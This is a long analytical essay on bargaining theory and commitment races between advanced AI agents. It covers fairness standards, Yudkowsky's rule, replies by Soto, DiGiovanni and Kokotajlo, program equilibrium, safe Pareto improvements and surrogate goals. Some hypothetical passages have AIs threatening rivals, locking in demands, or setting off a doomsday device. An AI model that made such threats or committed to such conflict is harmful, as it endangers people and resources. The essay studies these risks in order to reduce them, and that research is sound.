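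The theory describes a bargaining problem by the pairs of payoffs the parties can reach together and by the disagreement point. The payoffs are *utilities*, numbers that measure how strongly a party prefers one outcome to another. Their zero and unit are arbitrary, like those of temperatures in Celsius or Fahrenheit. John Nash proposed his solution in 1950 and supported it with axioms, conditions that a good rule ought to meet. In *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (1975), Kalai and Smorodinsky proved that a different set of four axioms also leaves exactly one solution, which isn't Nash's.

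According to Rachmilevitch's *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions*, the two solutions share three axioms and differ on a fourth.

- *Weak Pareto optimality*: no other feasible outcome is better for both parties.
- *Symmetry*: if swapping the parties leaves the problem unchanged, they get equal payoffs.
- *Independence of equivalent utility representations*: measuring one party's utility in different units, or from a different zero, doesn't change the actual outcome.
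- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives* (Nash only): removing options that the parties weren't going to choose doesn't change the choice.
- *Monotonicity* (Kalai-Smorodinsky only): if new options let a party get at least as much as before at every level of the other's payoff, and the other's best possible payoff stays the same, that party doesn't end up with less.

If the parties can trade payoff at a constant rate, as when they divide money and care equally about each unit, the three common axioms determine the answer. Rachmilevitch notes that every solution satisfying them then gives each party at least half of the most it could get, which leaves only the midpoint. So two agents dividing a pie of 10 can hold quite different theories of fairness and still agree on 5 each.

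Suppose two agents, A and B, can reach the payoffs (0, 10), (6, 8) and (10, 0), with A's payoff first, and anything in between by tossing a weighted coin. If they fail to agree, both get 0. The Nash solution maximizes the product of their gains, so it is (6, 8), where the product is 48. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of its best possible payoff, which is 10 for both, so it is (6.67, 6.67).

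A prefers the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and B prefers the Nash solution. If each commits to its preferred solution, A demands 6.67 and B demands 8. But if A gets 6.67, B can get at most 6.67, so the demands are incompatible and both agents get nothing, even though neither demand is extreme.

Each can also point to a real fault in the other's standard. Adding (5, 10) to the options lets A get more than before when B's payoff is above 8, and just as much as before when it is lower. Yet the Nash solution moves to (5, 10), and A's payoff falls from 6 to 5. A can fairly complain that better options shouldn't leave it worse off.

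B can also complain that a rule shouldn't depend on options that nobody was going to take. Suppose we remove from the original problem every outcome that gives A more than 6.67. Neither solution had picked any of these outcomes, and (6.67, 6.67) is still available. But A's best possible payoff falls from 10 to 6.67, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves to about (5.45, 8.18). The axioms make both complaints precise, but they don't determine which matters more.

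Yudkowsky's rule would reduce the harm from this conflict but not eliminate it. Suppose each agent judges the other's demand by its own preferred solution. If A demands 6.67 and B thinks A should have 6, B accepts 90% of the time. If B demands 8 and A thinks B should have 6.67, A accepts about 83% of the time. The agents thus lose between a tenth and a sixth of their deals when they disagree over two textbook solutions, which is a real loss but far smaller than they would suffer in an all-out war.

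Some other sets of axioms lead to an *egalitarian* solution, which gives both parties equal utility. In the example it also picks (6.67, 6.67), but only because of the units. Measuring A's payoffs in units half as large would change the outcome it picks, but not the outcomes picked by the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions. Two agents with nothing in common may have no agreed way to compare their utilities, which makes the egalitarian standard harder for them to share.

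### A standard that ignores threats

Both textbook solutions measure gains from the disagreement point, so an agent can improve its share by making disagreement worse for the other side. Suppose A and B are splitting 10 evenly, and A acquires a button that would reduce B's payoff by 4 and leave A's unchanged. If A can establish that it will press the button unless they agree, the disagreement point moves from (0, 0) to (0, −4). The Nash solution then gives A 7 and B 3, even though A never presses the button. Such a standard of fairness gives agents a motive to acquire threats and to commit to them early.

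*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, the third in a series of online essays, tries to find a standard without this defect. The earlier essays connect the Nash solution to the Shapley value and the *CoCo* ("cooperative-competitive") *value*. Calculating the CoCo value involves imagining that the players split into two opposing coalitions, each of which tries to maximise its own utility minus the other's. Threats affect the result because a coalition scores just as well by destroying 4 units of the other side's utility as by gaining 4 for itself. In the example above, the CoCo value also gives A 7 and B 3.

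The proposed replacement is the *ROSE value*. Its main attraction is a theorem that adding buttons that destroy the other player's payoff doesn't change the value, however powerful the buttons are and even if only one player's button works. A and B would therefore still get 5 each. A responder could use the ROSE value as the standard in Yudkowsky's rule, and a demander would then gain nothing from building weapons or from threatening early to use them.

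One of several objections to the proposal concerns a baker, Bob, who has already made some bread and can either give it to Alice or throw it away. Since throwing it away does Bob no good, his refusal to hand it over counts as a threat under the ROSE value, and Alice owes him only about a cent, which is too little for a baker to live on. Bob can avoid this by bargaining with Alice before he bakes, when declining would still save him the flour and the work. But then the fair price depends on when they start to bargain, and agents could disagree about that as well.

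A game can also have more than one ROSE point, so two agents who both accept the standard may still favour different divisions. The essay's author suggested that they could bargain over which point to choose, then bargain over whatever remained in dispute, with less at stake each time. A critic replied that this process approaches an efficient outcome without reaching it, and that one obstinate player could put the whole agreement at risk over the last small amount in dispute.

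The essay ends with a problem about conditional threats that the ROSE value doesn't handle. Its author later announced a successor that seemed to avoid the problem, found that it didn't, and then reported another that provably does, though much work remains. This is progress towards a standard that capable agents might accept, but it also shows how hard it has been for people who share an outlook and a goal to settle on one.

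### Soto's reply

Yudkowsky's rule works by changing what the other side finds profitable. Martín Soto, a decision theory researcher, replied that the other side can try the same thing on the responder. Suppose a rival believes that its own fair share is 7. It sees that the responder's rule treats 5 as fair, and refuses to deal with anyone who holds that standard. The responder now gets nothing if it keeps its standard and 3 if it adopts the rival's, so if it does whatever is best for itself, it gives up its idea of fairness.

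The two policies have the same structure. Each succeeds against an agent that adjusts, but if neither agent adjusts, both agents lose. So an agent has to decide whether to shape the other side's incentives or respond to the incentives the other side has set. Soto thinks this trade-off is central to the problem, and that an agent's choice will depend on what it initially believed about others.

Yudkowsky answered that superintelligences wouldn't play a game in which each picks a level of sophistication and the higher level takes 9 out of 10. He expects them to bargain in a way that gives an opponent no reason to become more sophisticated, as long as both have reached some minimum level. If an opponent foolishly tried anyway, Yudkowsky would refuse every offer below 9, and no level of sophistication would change his behaviour.

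Soto accepted that a superintelligence could act like this, and that most conceivably might, but he saw no argument that it was likely. The principle that one should never reward an opponent for being more sophisticated is itself a notion of fairness, one level up from a view about how to divide a pie, and agents might disagree about it for the same reasons. For example, a young superintelligence might believe that most others are simulating it and will do whatever suits them best given what they find. It would then have good reason to be stubborn. Soto added that an agent that refuses also loses whatever it would have received.

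Discussing his later essay *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Soto wrote that he had still seen no convincing argument that most superintelligences would converge on compatible notions of fairness. He also rejected the general inference that a superintelligence can surely solve a problem that seems hard to people. As a Go program improves, it finds it easier to beat a human but not a copy of itself, and reaching an efficient bargain may be more like the second task. Smarter agents can find better ways to coordinate, but also better ways to take a slightly larger share.

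The comparison with Go shows that superior intelligence doesn't guarantee agreement, but it exaggerates the difficulty, because two bargainers can both do well, while a Go player can beat a copy of itself only if the copy loses. Soto is also less pessimistic than the comparison suggests. He thinks superintelligences are unlikely to coordinate easily and immediately, but he thinks it highly likely that most of their deliberation would be safe, for reasons related to their values and habits of thought.

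### DiGiovanni's reply

In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni (2023) calls it the "Fair Policy" to demand a fair share and refuse unfair demands in proportion to their unfairness. He argues that even if everyone who wants a fair division has the same division in mind, the policy prevents conflict only if nearly all capable agents adopt it, or if those who don't will adjust to those who do.

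Nearly all agents might adopt it if they reasoned in the same way and knew that they did, because each could then treat its own choice as settling what the others choose. DiGiovanni doubts this. Agents may have to make high-stakes bargains well before they reach their full capability, especially if there is pressure to commit. They might still converge later if one way of bargaining worked best, but what works best depends on whom they bargain with. An AI whose early, low-stakes dealings were mostly with agents that gave in easily will have learned different habits from one that mostly met agents that refused to compromise, and both can be highly capable.

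The other possibility is that the counterpart adjusts. DiGiovanni asks why an agent that refuses to adjust for fear of exploitation should be confident that its counterpart will. The counterpart may have the same fear, reason that any compromise loses bargaining power, and adopt its own fixed constraint against yielding. Such an agent will look stupid when the pie is lost, but it may have made a sensible bet given what it believed at the time.

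Yudkowsky's second proposal is for agents who can agree on a procedure. Each agent lists outcomes, starting with the one it thinks is fair. Every later outcome is worse for that agent and slightly worse for the other, for example (100, 100), then (98, 99), then (96, 98). The two work down their lists until they reach the same outcome. The result wastes a little value but is better than fighting, and neither agent gains by starting from a more selfish idea of fairness.

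DiGiovanni agrees that the procedure has these virtues once both agents have accepted it, but objects that one of them may decline. In his example, Friendly is an AI with good values and Clippy is an AI without them. Clippy is confident that Friendly will back down if there is no procedure, and doesn't much mind a conflict. It also expects that if it accepts the procedure, Friendly will feel safe from the worst outcome and demand more. So Clippy opts out. Friendly could promise not to demand more, but Clippy would have to check how Friendly would have behaved in a situation that never arose. DiGiovanni suspects that Clippy is overconfident, though he says this needs a separate argument.

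He also argues that Yudkowsky's optimism comes from work on a different kind of problem. Yudkowsky traces it to his earlier work on the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each gain by betraying the other, but both would be better off if neither did. Yudkowsky doubted that two perfectly rational agents who knew each other to be so would be stuck with mutual betrayal, and he developed a decision theory on which they aren't. But players in that game agree on the outcome they would like to reach together and only need a way to reach it, while players in the ultimatum game and in Chicken want different outcomes. Solving the first kind of problem is therefore weak evidence that an agent can solve the second.

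DiGiovanni doesn't expect greedy demands to be normal. A fair demand is less risky because a wider range of agents will accept it, and evolution tends to favour a preference for symmetrical divisions. He thinks smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall. He objects to treating this as guaranteed, because some AIs may have unusual values and consider a fight worth risking.

### Kokotajlo's middle position

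Kokotajlo accepted most of what Yudkowsky said about ideal agents. He had always meant the races to be a problem for agents that weigh only the consequences of each option, and an agent that refuses 6 on principle isn't one of those. He agreed that agents who deserve to be called rational would probably handle such cases well, but he worried about the AIs that people will actually build.

An AI could acquire the narrower way of thinking from designers who took it from a textbook, or from its surroundings early in its development. That way of thinking works well when an agent is alone, and often when it isn't, so the fault may go unnoticed. By the time the AI can change how it makes decisions, it may already be in a race to commit.

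He also gave reasons for hope. Threatening others is worthwhile if they are likely to give in, but it wastes resources if many of them have defences against exploitation. People have acquired such defences through evolution and culture, and AIs that learn from people may inherit them. One could also build an agent that checks every plan for signs that someone is exploiting it, although a clever adversary might find a form of exploitation the check misses.

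A small calculation supports both the hope and the worry. Suppose a population contains *hardliners*, who always demand 8, *yielders*, who ask for 5 and accept any demand, and *rule-followers*, who ask for 5 and apply Yudkowsky's rule. Nobody can tell the types apart in advance. Hardliners get 8 from yielders, 5 on average from rule-followers, and nothing from one another. Rule-followers get 5 from everyone except hardliners, from whom they average 1.25. Hardliners do worse than rule-followers if there are no yielders, but better once there are more than about 5 yielders for every 12 hardliners.

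But yielders get 2 from each hardliner, which is more than rule-followers get. An agent that nobody can recognise as a rule-follower would therefore do better by yielding, because the deterrent it helps to maintain mostly benefits others. The rule is much more attractive if others can see that an agent follows it, because they then demand less from that agent in particular.

Human society gives mixed evidence. Kokotajlo observes that most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they love, but kidnapping is rare in most countries because governments suppress it. People get along tolerably well, but largely because someone enforces the rules. AIs that learned to bargain from people might do no better, and might do worse against threats unlike any in human history.

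Yudkowsky has since narrowed his claim. He agreed that there is a basic structural problem he doesn't know how to resolve, and said he had been describing properties a solution should have. So his rule is best read as a sketch of how ideal agents might behave in one simple game. Nobody has extended it to a general theory of how to decide.

### Agents that learn their standards

Developers train language models on overlapping collections of human text, which include many examples of people splitting things evenly. This might lead models from different developers to the same answer when the parties are in the same position. It is less likely to help in cases like the one with corners (0, 10), (6, 8) and (10, 0), where human custom suggests no obvious answer and textbooks give at least two. Further training could also make models' answers diverge, for instance if one developer rewards a negotiating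 agent for profit and another for closing deals.

### What would settle the question

Bargaining theory already has several uniqueness theorems, each showing that only one solution satisfies a particular set of axioms. A new theorem of this kind would support Yudkowsky only if capable agents had reason to accept its axioms before they knew which side the result would favour. The axioms would also have to deal with threats and give a single answer even when the parties are in different positions. A proof that no rule can do all of this would count heavily against him, because even agents acting in good faith would then have to choose between standards.

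Convergence on what is fair is easier to measure than to prove. Researchers could give models from different developers a large set of lopsided bargaining problems and have each model submit a binding demand without seeing the other's. If the demands were almost always compatible, including where the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions differ, incompatible ideas of fairness would be a minor worry for those models. The worry would be serious if demands were compatible between copies of one model but often incompatible between models from different developers. Agreement to split a simple pie equally would be very weak evidence of convergence, because every standard discussed here recommends an equal split.

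The same experiment could show whether a model has a consistent standard of fairness. Researchers would give it each problem twice, once as A and once as B. A model that favours the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as A and the Nash solution as B is choosing whichever gives it more. Two such models would make incompatible demands even if both could state the same theory of fairness.

Researchers could also tell a model that its counterpart follows Yudkowsky's rule and measure how often the model lowers its demand. The break-even rates are 40% for a demand of 6 and 20% for a demand of 8. Rates well above these would favour Yudkowsky even if agents never fully agreed about fairness. Much lower rates would support DiGiovanni, because the other side would seldom be adjusting.

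## Whether conditional commitments remove the reason to hurry

An agent hurries to commit because it may lose its bargaining position if it waits. If agents could keep thinking without weakening their positions, they would still disagree about fairness, but none would need to settle those disagreements early. A conditional commitment seems to make this possible, because the agent can bind itself now to a rule that depends on what it later learns about the other side. But the agent must still choose the rule, and it may have reason to hurry that choice.

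### Acting on early beliefs

An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best given its early beliefs, including how that policy responds to new information. The standard example is *counterfactual mugging*. A stranger tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, he pays the agent $1,000, but only if he predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $450 on average, so an updateless agent pays on heads even though it then knows it will get nothing back.

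*A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* continues the story. The stranger returns a week later and makes the same request, saying he is still using the same toss. The odds are still even by the agent's early beliefs, so paying looks as good as it did before. The agent has known for a week that the coin landed heads, but this doesn't change what it does.

An agent's early beliefs about other agents are more likely to be wrong than its beliefs about a coin. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin) illustrates the danger with a version of Chicken. Alice faces a driver who predicts her policy perfectly and chooses his best reply. She gets 0 if she holds course and he swerves, −1 if she swerves and he holds course, and −10 if they crash. Her best policy is to hold course whatever he does, because he will foresee this and swerve.

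But some drivers may be "crazy" and hold course no matter what. If a fraction *p* of drivers are crazy, always holding course gives Alice −10*p* on average. Being ready to swerve gives her −1, because even an ordinary driver foresees that she will swerve and holds course. She should be ready to swerve if *p* is above one tenth. If she commits to always holding course before it occurs to her that crazy drivers exist, she will crash into every one she meets. With 30% of drivers crazy, she loses 3 on average instead of 1.

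Macé and colleagues call an agent *closed-minded* if it keeps to its policy after discovering a possibility it had overlooked. An *open-minded* agent works out what it should have believed at the start had it thought of this possibility, and switches to the policy that would have looked best given those beliefs. Hasty commitments do less harm to an open-minded agent because it can correct some of its mistakes.

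But others can exploit an open-minded agent. Suppose Alice only thinks of crazy drivers when she sees someone hold course, and so she swerves. An ordinary driver who foresees this will hold course on purpose. She gets −1 against him, although he would have swerved if she had been closed-minded. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always follow the policy that is best according to its improved beliefs and also be safe from this kind of exploitation. They would accept some exploitation, but they note that an open-minded agent may want to become closed-minded, for example because others can simulate a fixed policy more easily, which makes it a more effective commitment. The agent would then have a reason to close its mind early.

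Soto thinks every agent faces this trade-off between adapting to rivals and resisting their influence. Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent has no reason to fear information, since it reacts to each fact as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but replied that the earlier self still has to decide, before it has thought much, which facts should affect its behaviour. Agents with different early beliefs may decide differently and end up in conflict.

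An agent could compromise by being updateless about what it observes but acting on everything it works out by reasoning, so it never has a motive to avoid thinking. Soto doubts that every rival would show the same restraint. A rival could commit before reasoning any further, and the agent would then work out that the rival had committed and give way.

### Postponing thought about rivals

An agent could think about everything except what its rivals will do, settle its own policy, and only then look at theirs. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an online essay about artificial superintelligence (ASI), originally argued that this removes the time pressure. An agent must commit before it reads a rival's commitment, but it can choose when to do that reading. The only other deadline comes when the agent has used so much computation that rivals no longer have enough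 computing power to simulate it, which is probably far off.

One problem is that an agent can hardly think about a bargain without learning something about its rival, because even the basic incentives suggest what the rival is likely to do. In April 2025 the essay's author added a note admitting that an agent might accidentally imagine its rival accurately, and gave the solution a 75% chance of working.

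Three days later, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw. An agent that plans to refuse every unfair demand could make an exception for any rival that committed itself before it could have known about the exception. The exception helps the agent when it meets such a rival, and it can't encourage rivals to commit early, because it excludes everyone it might influence. But if sensible agents all make this exception, agents that commit early and without thinking will do best. The author therefore withdrew the claim that influence from rivals is easy to resist.

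A reader of the essay argued that refusing a rigid agent punishes the earlier decision to make it rigid. If many agents exploited the exception, others would start to suspect every rigid agent and refuse them all. The author thought this might be right but wasn't sure. The answer depends on whether those who create rigid agents respond to how others treat those agents. A developer who copies whatever has worked before does respond, even if the resulting agent never thinks about its rivals.

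### Programs that read each other

Agents that can read each other's programs could make more precise conditional commitments. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, pointed out that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. He applied this to a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once, in which each player submits a program and a computer runs both. A program can cooperate if the other program's text is identical to its own, and betray otherwise.

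If both players submit this program, the texts match and both cooperate. If one player submits anything else, the other player's program betrays him. He then gets at most the payoff from mutual betrayal, which is less than the payoff from mutual cooperation. Neither player gains by switching alone, so the two programs are in *program equilibrium*. Neither player had to trust the other or commit first.

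Tennenholtz extended this to other games. A player's *minimax payoff* is the lowest payoff the other players can hold her to when she responds as well as she can. For any set of strategies that gives every player at least this much, each player can submit a program that contains all the strategies and instructions for punishing anyone whose program is different. If only one player submits a different program, the others hold her to her minimax payoff, so she gains nothing.

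Conditional commitments can also be circular. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, by Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, gives the example of two shops that each advertise a television at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices can satisfy both promises. To avoid this, each commitment must depend on the other side's commitment rather than its final action, and must specify a definite response to every commitment the other side could make. For example, if each shop posts a price of $500 and promises to sell for $50 less than the other's *posted* price, both sell at $450.

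In another of the paper's examples, a divorcing couple face a Prisoner's Dilemma and can hire lawyers. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. Hiring a flexible lawyer is at least as good as any other choice, whatever the other spouse does, so both spouses hire one and the lawyers cooperate.

Kalai and colleagues then proved a *commitment folk theorem* for two-player games. If the right set of conditional commitments is available, every pair of payoffs that the players can reach together and that gives each at least their minimax payoff results from some equilibrium. Either player can still play the original game without committing. The theorem also covers outcomes that the players can reach only by drawing lots. Each player's commitment contributes a random number, and a formula combines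 the two so that neither player can rig the draw.

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) extends the idea to private information. In its example, a country could avoid a war by letting inspectors confirm that its army is strong, but the inspectors would also discover where the country is vulnerable to a sneak attack. The country could safely prove its strength if it could disclose this information only to a rival that has committed not to use it for an attack.

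### Choosing among the programs

These theorems show that conditional commitments can lead to a good outcome, but also to many other outcomes. In the earlier example, where two agents divide a pie of ten, an agent that commits alone gets 8 and the other gets 2, but if both commit, each gets −*c*. Each agent's minimax payoff is 2, because it can always wait. By the commitment folk theorem, every division from 8 and 2 to 2 and 8 is an equilibrium, and so are wasteful outcomes in which each agent gets 3.

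Suppose agent A submits a program for a 7–3 split, agent B submits one for a 5–5 split, and each program commits to 8 if the two texts differ. The texts differ, so both programs commit to 8 and the agents collide, each getting −*c*, even though both commitments were conditional.

Tennenholtz's players submit their programs at the same time. Suppose instead that A can publish first and B can read A's program before choosing. A can then publish a program that offers B 2.1 if B submits a copy of it and commits A to 8 otherwise. B gets 2.1 by copying and at most 2 otherwise, so B copies, and A gets 7.9, almost as much as A could get from an early rigid commitment. In this game, conditional commitments preserve nearly all of the advantage of moving first, so the agents still have reason to hurry to publish. B can protect itself only by refusing to read A's program or by being known to reject such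 offers.

Programs that compare texts will also punish each other if they differ by one character, even when they behave identically. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call such equilibria "very brittle" in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. Agents would need to agree on the exact text beforehand, which gives each agent a further reason to publish first.

In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposed a program for the Prisoner's Dilemma that avoids this problem. With a small probability, it cooperates outright. Otherwise, it simulates the other program's response to it and copies that response. If the other program works the same way, each simulation can start another, but the process eventually ends because each one has some chance of cooperating outright. The program resembles tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games in which a player cooperates first and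 then copies the other player's last move.

Cooper and colleagues study a wider class of programs that simulate their opponents. These programs respond the same way to any two opponents that act alike, so a difference in wording no longer causes conflict. But agents that want different divisions of the pie will still write programs that act differently.

### Committing in stages

*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, June 2026) describes two agents, Alice and Bob, that don't have to choose a whole program at once. They interact in two phases. The second begins when each knows which single program the other has committed to. The programs then bargain by reporting their demands and what they will do if bargaining fails. They either reach compatible demands or lock in incompatible ones and carry out their fallback plans.

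For example, Alice's program might demand everything if it can prove that Bob's program would eventually accept. Otherwise, it would accept no less than half and fight if the two can't agree.

The agents could race in the first phase. At any moment, each agent can bind itself to a constraint on its eventual program, open or close a channel for learning about the other's commitments, or prepare by thinking and developing better ways to commit. The constraint can be a *partial commitment* that leaves most of the program open. For example, an agent might rule out accepting less than half, hand its remaining decisions to a successor with a known decision theory, or publish a set of impartial bargaining norms that others can audit.

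Partial commitments can make haste much less dangerous. Suppose two agents are dividing a pie of 10, and each commits early to accepting no less than 4. The two minimums are compatible, and the agents can take their time deciding how to split the remaining 2. But if each insists on at least 6, no division satisfies both. An agent that expects its rival to adapt has a motive to set a high minimum and announce it first, so agents could still race to set their minimums.

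Closing a channel can also give an agent more time to commit. Alice may want to use a sophisticated program that she can't yet credibly commit to. Meanwhile, Bob might commit to a high demand, but only if he expects this to influence her. If she can show him that she won't learn of his commitment, he has no reason to make it. DiGiovanni warns that this is risky because Bob may do the same. Alice also has to close her channel, and show Bob that she has, before he commits.

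DiGiovanni's model is qualitative and doesn't predict how quickly agents will commit. It assumes that every commitment is fully credible, that the agents have no private information, and that only two interact at a time. It leaves out the choices of human developers, who might make partial commitments for their AIs before the AIs can make any themselves. But it doesn't assume that the agents commit at the same moment, that their beliefs about each other are accurate, or that they reach an equilibrium. The folk theorems need assumptions of this kind, which may well be false in a race.

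### Safe Pareto improvements

Some proposals are meant to make collisions less harmful without preventing the race. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change in how agents bargain that leaves each of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. In a 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk considers such changes especially robust because the agents don't have to agree on what is fair and neither has to give up bargaining power.

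*Simulated conflict* is one example. Suppose two AIs each demand 6 of a pie worth 10 and will fight if refused. Each has an even chance of winning the whole pie, but both lose 4 by fighting, so each expects 5 − 4 = 1. If they instead agree to simulate the war and give the pie to the simulated winner, each expects 5. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton) describes a similar arrangement, a lottery in which each side's chance of winning equals its chance of winning the war.

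But making conflict less destructive can change how the agents bargain. An AI facing a demand for 6, which leaves it 4, would accept if refusing meant a real war, from which it expects 1. If the war would only be simulated, it expects 5 from fighting and would refuse. The agents must therefore commit to bargaining as if the war were still real.

In the earlier example of a pie of ten, suppose an agreement removed the damage of 10 that a collision does to each agent. If the agents kept committing as rarely as before, each one's average payoff would rise from 4.4 to 4.8. If they adjusted to the new payoffs, it would fall to 3.2. The agreement helps only if it doesn't lead the agents to commit more often.

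A *renegotiation program* is one way to prevent this. It follows the agent's original strategy whether or not the other side also renegotiates. If both sides renegotiate and their demands lead to conflict, each program proposes a less destructive outcome, and they adopt it if their proposals match. The Center on Long-Term Risk imagines two AIs negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands 50%. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation programs, they make the same demands, but if those lead to conflict, they can agree to fight for control without the device.

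The proposals might not match. One agent may accept only a lottery based on its true odds of winning, while the other insists on even odds. The agents then face a new bargaining problem, and each has a reason to commit to its preferred proposal first. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton construct strategies that limit the loss without requiring the agents to agree on one proposal. Each agent does at least as well as it would under the efficient deal it likes least. In a dispute over a pie, that deal gives the agent nothing, so the strategies prevent the extra damage from fighting, but the agent could still lose the pie.

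An agent will adopt such a strategy only if it expects to benefit. In the analysis by Macé and colleagues, this depends on three assumptions.

- *Simultaneous commitment*: the agents choose their strategies independently, so neither can influence the other by announcing its choice first. The Center on Long-Term Risk says that its unpublished work suggests the main argument doesn't need this assumption, but it has yet to check this precisely.
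- *Beliefs about those who opt out*: an agent doesn't expect its offer to make a rival that declines it bargain harder. The offer can exclude rivals that do so, which should discourage them. But a rival may ignore the details and demand more from anyone known to use safe Pareto improvements.
- *Verifiable counterfactual behaviour*: each agent can check what the other's program would have done in response to other commitments. Otherwise it can't tell whether the other side has raised its demands because conflict has become safer.

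The assumption that agents commit simultaneously bears most directly on commitment races. If the agents can act at different times, they may also have to hurry to adopt the safe Pareto improvement. *Surrogate goals* are a possible example. An agent gives its successor a new goal that the agent doesn't otherwise care about, so that rivals threaten the new goal instead of the original one. The successor concedes as readily as it would to a threat against the original goal, but the agent loses nothing it cares about if a rival carries out its threat.

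The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before making other bargaining commitments. An agent that sets its demands first, knowing that a surrogate goal will later absorb threats, has less reason to keep those demands modest. It might demand 60% whether or not its counterpart takes part, even though it would have demanded only 50% if it had known the counterpart wouldn't. Researchers disagree about whether counterparts would object to this. If counterparts would object, agents have a reason to adopt surrogate goals early.

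A hasty commitment can also rule out safe Pareto improvements. Suppose two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource, and each can verify the other's commitment only after a delay. Both may commit before either learns that their demands conflict. If they made no provision for renegotiation, their successors can't add one.

Each AI could promise to withdraw its demand if it turns out to be incompatible with the other's. But it may keep its demand unconditional for fear that the other will see this promise and demand more. Human developers might make a similar mistake by forbidding an AI, as a safety measure, to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could approve the change, the AI couldn't adopt a surrogate goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but doesn't think this is overwhelmingly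 likely.

### A delay before commitments bind

The *boomerang protocol*, proposed online, lets agents withdraw a commitment during a fixed delay before it becomes binding. Agents submit their commitments to a shared system, such as a blockchain network or an international body, which records when each one arrives. Before the delay ends, each agent must send the system an encrypted record of its decision to keep or withdraw its commitment. It reveals the decision only after the delay ends, and the system checks it against the record. Only the agent that committed later may make its decision depend on the other's.

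Suppose Alice commits to holding course in Chicken, and Bob does the same a second later, before he hears about her commitment. With ordinary commitments they would crash. Under the protocol, Bob can decide to withdraw if Alice doesn't. Alice keeps her commitment, so Bob's lapses and he swerves. Bob could still hold course and hope to frighten her, but both know that she committed first and that only he has the safe option of withdrawing if the other doesn't.

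Alice and Bob can improve on this result under a further rule, which lets Alice make her withdrawal depend on Bob keeping a promise. In the proposal's example, if Bob swerves, Alice gets 10 and he gets −20. Bob might instead offer to stop if Alice stops too, to admit publicly that she is the braver driver, and to pay her 1. She would then get 11 and he would get −1.

The protocol aims only to confine the race to the start, so agents still have a reason to hurry. For example, Alice gains 10 instead of losing 20 because she was one second faster. Agents might even commit more hastily, since they expect to be able to withdraw. The protocol works only if agents can't easily bind themselves elsewhere. An agent could announce its decision publicly and have a trusted third party submit the encrypted record, which would make the commitment credible before the deadline. An agent might also refuse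 to withdraw to build a reputation for ruthlessness.

### Graded punishment

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* also proposes a way for agents to commit without seeing each other's demands and still avoid disaster if the demands add up to slightly more than the whole pie. Each agent commits to demanding a certain share and to a punishment that grows with the excess. For example, an agent that demands 51% lets the other keep up to 49% and destroys anything above that. It then destroys another half a percentage point of the other's share for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%.

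If both agents do this, each first destroys one percentage point of the other's 50% share. Each then has less than it demanded, so each destroys a little more of the other's share, and the process converges on 47% each. The same formula gives the results for larger demands.

| Each agent's demand | Each agent's final share | Pie lost |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 51% | 47% | 6% |
| 55% | 35% | 30% |
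| 60% | 20% | 60% |
| 66.7% | 0% | 100% |

The further punishment deters greedy demands. Without it, an agent could demand 70% and get it if the other asked for only 30%. If the other asked for 51%, the greedy agent would still get 49%, so it would have nothing to lose by demanding 70%.

Graded punishment therefore gives a demander a stronger reason for restraint than Yudkowsky's rule does. If one agent demands 60% and the other demands 50%, the greedier agent gets 40% and the other gets 30%, whereas under Yudkowsky's rule they would average 50% and 33%. But when both agents are sincere, graded punishment makes them lose more of the pie, 30% instead of about 17%.

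The essay no longer claims that agents can easily avoid influence from rivals, but it still suggests that graded punishment might work. The argument now assumes that a race takes place and that the demands overlap only a little. The essay predicts that superintelligent agents will guess each other's demands well enough to keep the overlap small. In the table, though, guesses 10 points too high on both sides waste more than half the pie.

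### Does the hurry disappear or move?

A theorem could show that there is no reason to hurry by proving that an agent that chooses its program last can expect to do as well as one that chooses first. The proof would have to cover a wide range of beliefs about rivals, including mistaken ones. The division of 7.9 and 2.1 shows that the result doesn't hold for program games in general. An agent can protect itself by insisting on a minimum share, blocking communication or refusing to change its mind, but each of these works best if adopted before its rival commits. The proof would therefore need a protection that works just as well when adopted late.

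If no such protection exists, agents will hurry at an earlier stage instead, where hurrying may do much less harm. A race to adopt minimum shares of 4 out of 10 wastes nothing, and agents can probably choose such a minimum safely without much thought. A race to close channels is more dangerous, because two agents that can't see each other's commitments may make incompatible demands. Kokotajlo's worry would be much weaker if researchers found early commitments that are simple, compatible with one another and attractive to agents with very different beliefs.

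The most useful result about safe Pareto improvements would cover agents that commit one after another. If the second agent still gains by taking part, neither has to hurry to adopt the improvement. But if only surrogate goals adopted before all other bargaining commitments work, agents will have to adopt them early, and developers may have to make that choice for them.

Experiments could look for the same shift by giving agents a bargaining problem first with only rigid commitments and then with partial and conditional ones. If agents then settled their demands later and didn't rush to do anything else, the new options would have removed the hurry. If they instead rushed to set minimum shares, appoint successors or close channels in the opening rounds, the new options would only have changed what agents hurry to do.

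## What it costs to verify a commitment

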